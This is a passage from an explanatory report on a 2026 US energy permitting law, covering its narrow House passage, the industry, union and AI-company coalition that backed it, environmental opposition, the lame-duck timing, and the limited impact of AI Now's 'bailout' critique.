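The House accepted the Senate's text on 1 December by 249 to 176. The majority consisted of 202 Republicans, 46 Democrats and one independent, according to Geman (2026) in *House sends sweeping energy permitting bill to Trump*. If those 46 Democrats had voted no, the bill would have failed by 203 to 222. They included James Clyburn and Steny Hoyer, both formerly in the party's leadership, according to Chastain (2026) in *House Passes Permitting Reform Bill With 46 Democrats Joining Republicans*. Most Democrats in each chamber opposed the Act, but it could not have passed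 either chamber without the minority who supported it.

Trump signed the Act on 3 December at the Interior Department. *Trump signs permitting bill into law* (Portuondo, 2026) reports that he promised the biggest boom in infrastructure investment since the country built its interstate highways. The White House estimated the new energy investment at $1.5 trillion. That figure equals the upper end of the 2025 estimate for all projects in federal permitting, many of which would have gone ahead without the Act.

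### Who wanted the Act, and who didn't

The Act had the support of the oil and gas industry, the main renewable energy trade groups, big business associations, the AFL-CIO (the country's largest federation of unions) and many industrial unions. These groups rarely agree on energy, but each had something to gain. Oil and gas companies could build pipelines more easily. Wind and solar companies got more transmission lines and some protection against an administration that had been obstructing them. Both industries got fewer lawsuits. Unions could expect construction work whichever industry did the building.

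Independent power companies wanted the Act too. Edwards quotes Todd Snitchler, the head of their trade association, as saying voters had asked for affordable, reliable electricity "and the Senate listened".

Most of the large environmental groups opposed it, including the League of Conservation Voters, the Sierra Club and the National Wildlife Federation. They feared that it would weaken the laws they use to fight pipelines and other fossil fuel projects. The exceptions were mostly climate groups such as Evergreen Action and C2ES Action, whose priority is building clean power. Those groups have less to lose from limits on lawsuits than groups that regularly go to court to protect the environment.

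AI companies and their allies also pressed for permitting reform. Johnson (2026), in *Permitting the AI Bubble*, cites a September 2025 letter in which a coalition asked Congress to finish permitting reform before its term ended, partly so that American companies could build data centers. The coalition wanted faster reviews, limits on state water certification, and easier approval and financing for transmission lines. Johnson calls the signers industry "front groups" and says the Act met their demands exactly.

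The overlap is real, but AI companies joined a coalition that mostly existed already. Pipeline companies had wanted limits on water certification for years, and clean energy groups had wanted the transmission provisions for about as long. Data centers' demand for power did, however, give everyone in the coalition a more urgent argument.

### Could Democrats have got a better bill in 2027?

Some Democrats thought so. Warnock said he believed Congress could negotiate a better bill in its next term. Representative Melanie Stansbury, who is from New Mexico, like Heinrich, called the Act "a bad deal, at a bad time, that does bad things" in a post collected on More Than Just Parks' *The Permitting Bill (BAAJA)*.

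The case for waiting was that Democrats would soon control both chambers and could then have dropped the historic preservation changes, kept more power for the courts, or charged data centers more. Edwards (2026) notes in *How Democrats could unleash sweeping data center crackdown* that several prominent Democrats had campaigned on making data centers pay more of their costs. Waiting a year would also have done little harm to the grid, since the first big transmission lines under the Act won't open until the 2030s.

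The Democratic sponsors had reasons not to wait. Heinrich argued that the bill would make data centers "pay their fair share", and Whitehouse wanted more renewable energy. Wind and solar developers needed immediate protection from the Trump administration. A later bill would still have needed Trump's signature and probably some Republican votes to reach 60 in the Senate. Blum reports that people considered any version less likely to pass under Democratic control, and that some form of permitting reform had been stalled in Congress for decades.

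The last permitting bill to fail, which opponents defeated in 2024, is a mixed precedent. Its 150-day limit on lawsuits returned in the Act two years later, but Republicans had won control of Congress in between, while this time Democrats were about to gain it.

Warnock was probably right that Democrats could have written a bill they preferred, but it is much less clear whether Trump would have signed it. Republicans would still have wanted pipelines and limits on lawsuits, so a 2027 deal would probably have looked like this one without some of the worst parts. Democrats had good reason to risk waiting for that deal if they cared most about the Tribes or the courts, and good reason not to if they cared most about transmission.

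The opponents' distrust of Trump also turned out to have some basis. Portuondo reports that the day before Trump signed the Act, the Environmental Protection Agency released a rule that sharply limits how states can use the Clean Water Act to oversee pipelines, mines and other energy projects. His administration, which would be the first to use the new law, was already weakening state oversight.

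Even senators who might run for president in 2028, who have a strong interest in reading voters correctly, split on the bill. More Than Just Parks reproduces a list of them by the NBC reporter Sahil Kapur. Among the Democrats, Ruben Gallego, Elissa Slotkin and Amy Klobuchar voted for the bill, while Cory Booker, Mark Kelly, Ossoff and Warnock voted against it. The Republicans Ted Cruz and Hawley also voted on opposite sides.

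### Was the lame duck a way around the voters?

Johnson predicted in October that the White House and Republicans would try to pass the Act before new opponents of data centers took office. They did, and Speaker Johnson's timetable shows that the change of control mattered to Republicans. Ohio voted Husted out in a campaign about data centers, but he was still a senator two weeks later, on 19 November, and was one of the 47 Republicans who voted for the Act.

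But the timing also has more ordinary explanations. Bills expire at the end of each Congress, so sponsors who introduce one on 30 September have to pass it in the lame-duck session or reintroduce it in the next Congress. Portuondo describes years of negotiation behind the Act. The push to finish before January 2027 dates back at least to the September 2025 letter, more than a year before anyone knew who would win.

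The timing probably decided the outcome, since a Democratic House would have been unlikely to pass a text its leaders opposed. AI Now and the other opponents can reasonably object that Congress should have left such a large law to the members voters had just elected. But the election didn't show that voters had rejected the law itself. Few of them had been asked about pipelines, court deadlines or historic preservation, and the campaigns that did mention data centers were often about electricity bills, which the Act's supporters also promised to cut.

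Each side read the election as support for its own position. Corbett (2026) reports in *Widely Criticized Industry-Backed Permitting Reform Bill Heads to Trump’s Desk* that the head of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a science advocacy group, said the Act "does not reflect the change that voters demanded from Congress". Abigail Dillen of Earthjustice Action said Americans had voted to check Trump's "lawlessness". Snitchler thought they had voted for cheap power. AI Now's interpretation has better evidence than the others because voters in dozens of towns answered a question about data centers. But that question was about building them nearby, and the Act does not change who makes that decision.

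### The response to AI Now's statement

The AI Now Institute published its statement on 13 November, four days after the Senate first voted to move the bill forward. The statement seems to have had little effect. No member of Congress appears to have cited it in public, though staff may have read it privately. Johnson quoted it on 16 November in a newsletter that also urged readers to lobby senators and attend a rally the next day for a data center moratorium.

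The reasons senators gave for voting no differed from AI Now's objections. Hawley came closest when he complained that the bill favored data centers, but his concern was farmland. Warnock wanted more local input, and Cortez Masto objected to the treatment of Tribes. None of the three called the Act a bailout when explaining their votes, even though Myers West had warned a Senate committee about an AI bailout in June.

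The press also mostly ignored the bailout charge. Geman and Edwards covered the final votes without mentioning AI Now or a bailout. The more common complaint was that the Act was a "giveaway" to data centers, which people could make without believing that AI companies were in trouble. Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer made the bailout argument at length in *The Nation* on 25 November, but by then the Senate had passed the bill. They wrote for groups that had been making their own case against an AI bailout, so the article is weak evidence that AI Now's statement had caught on.
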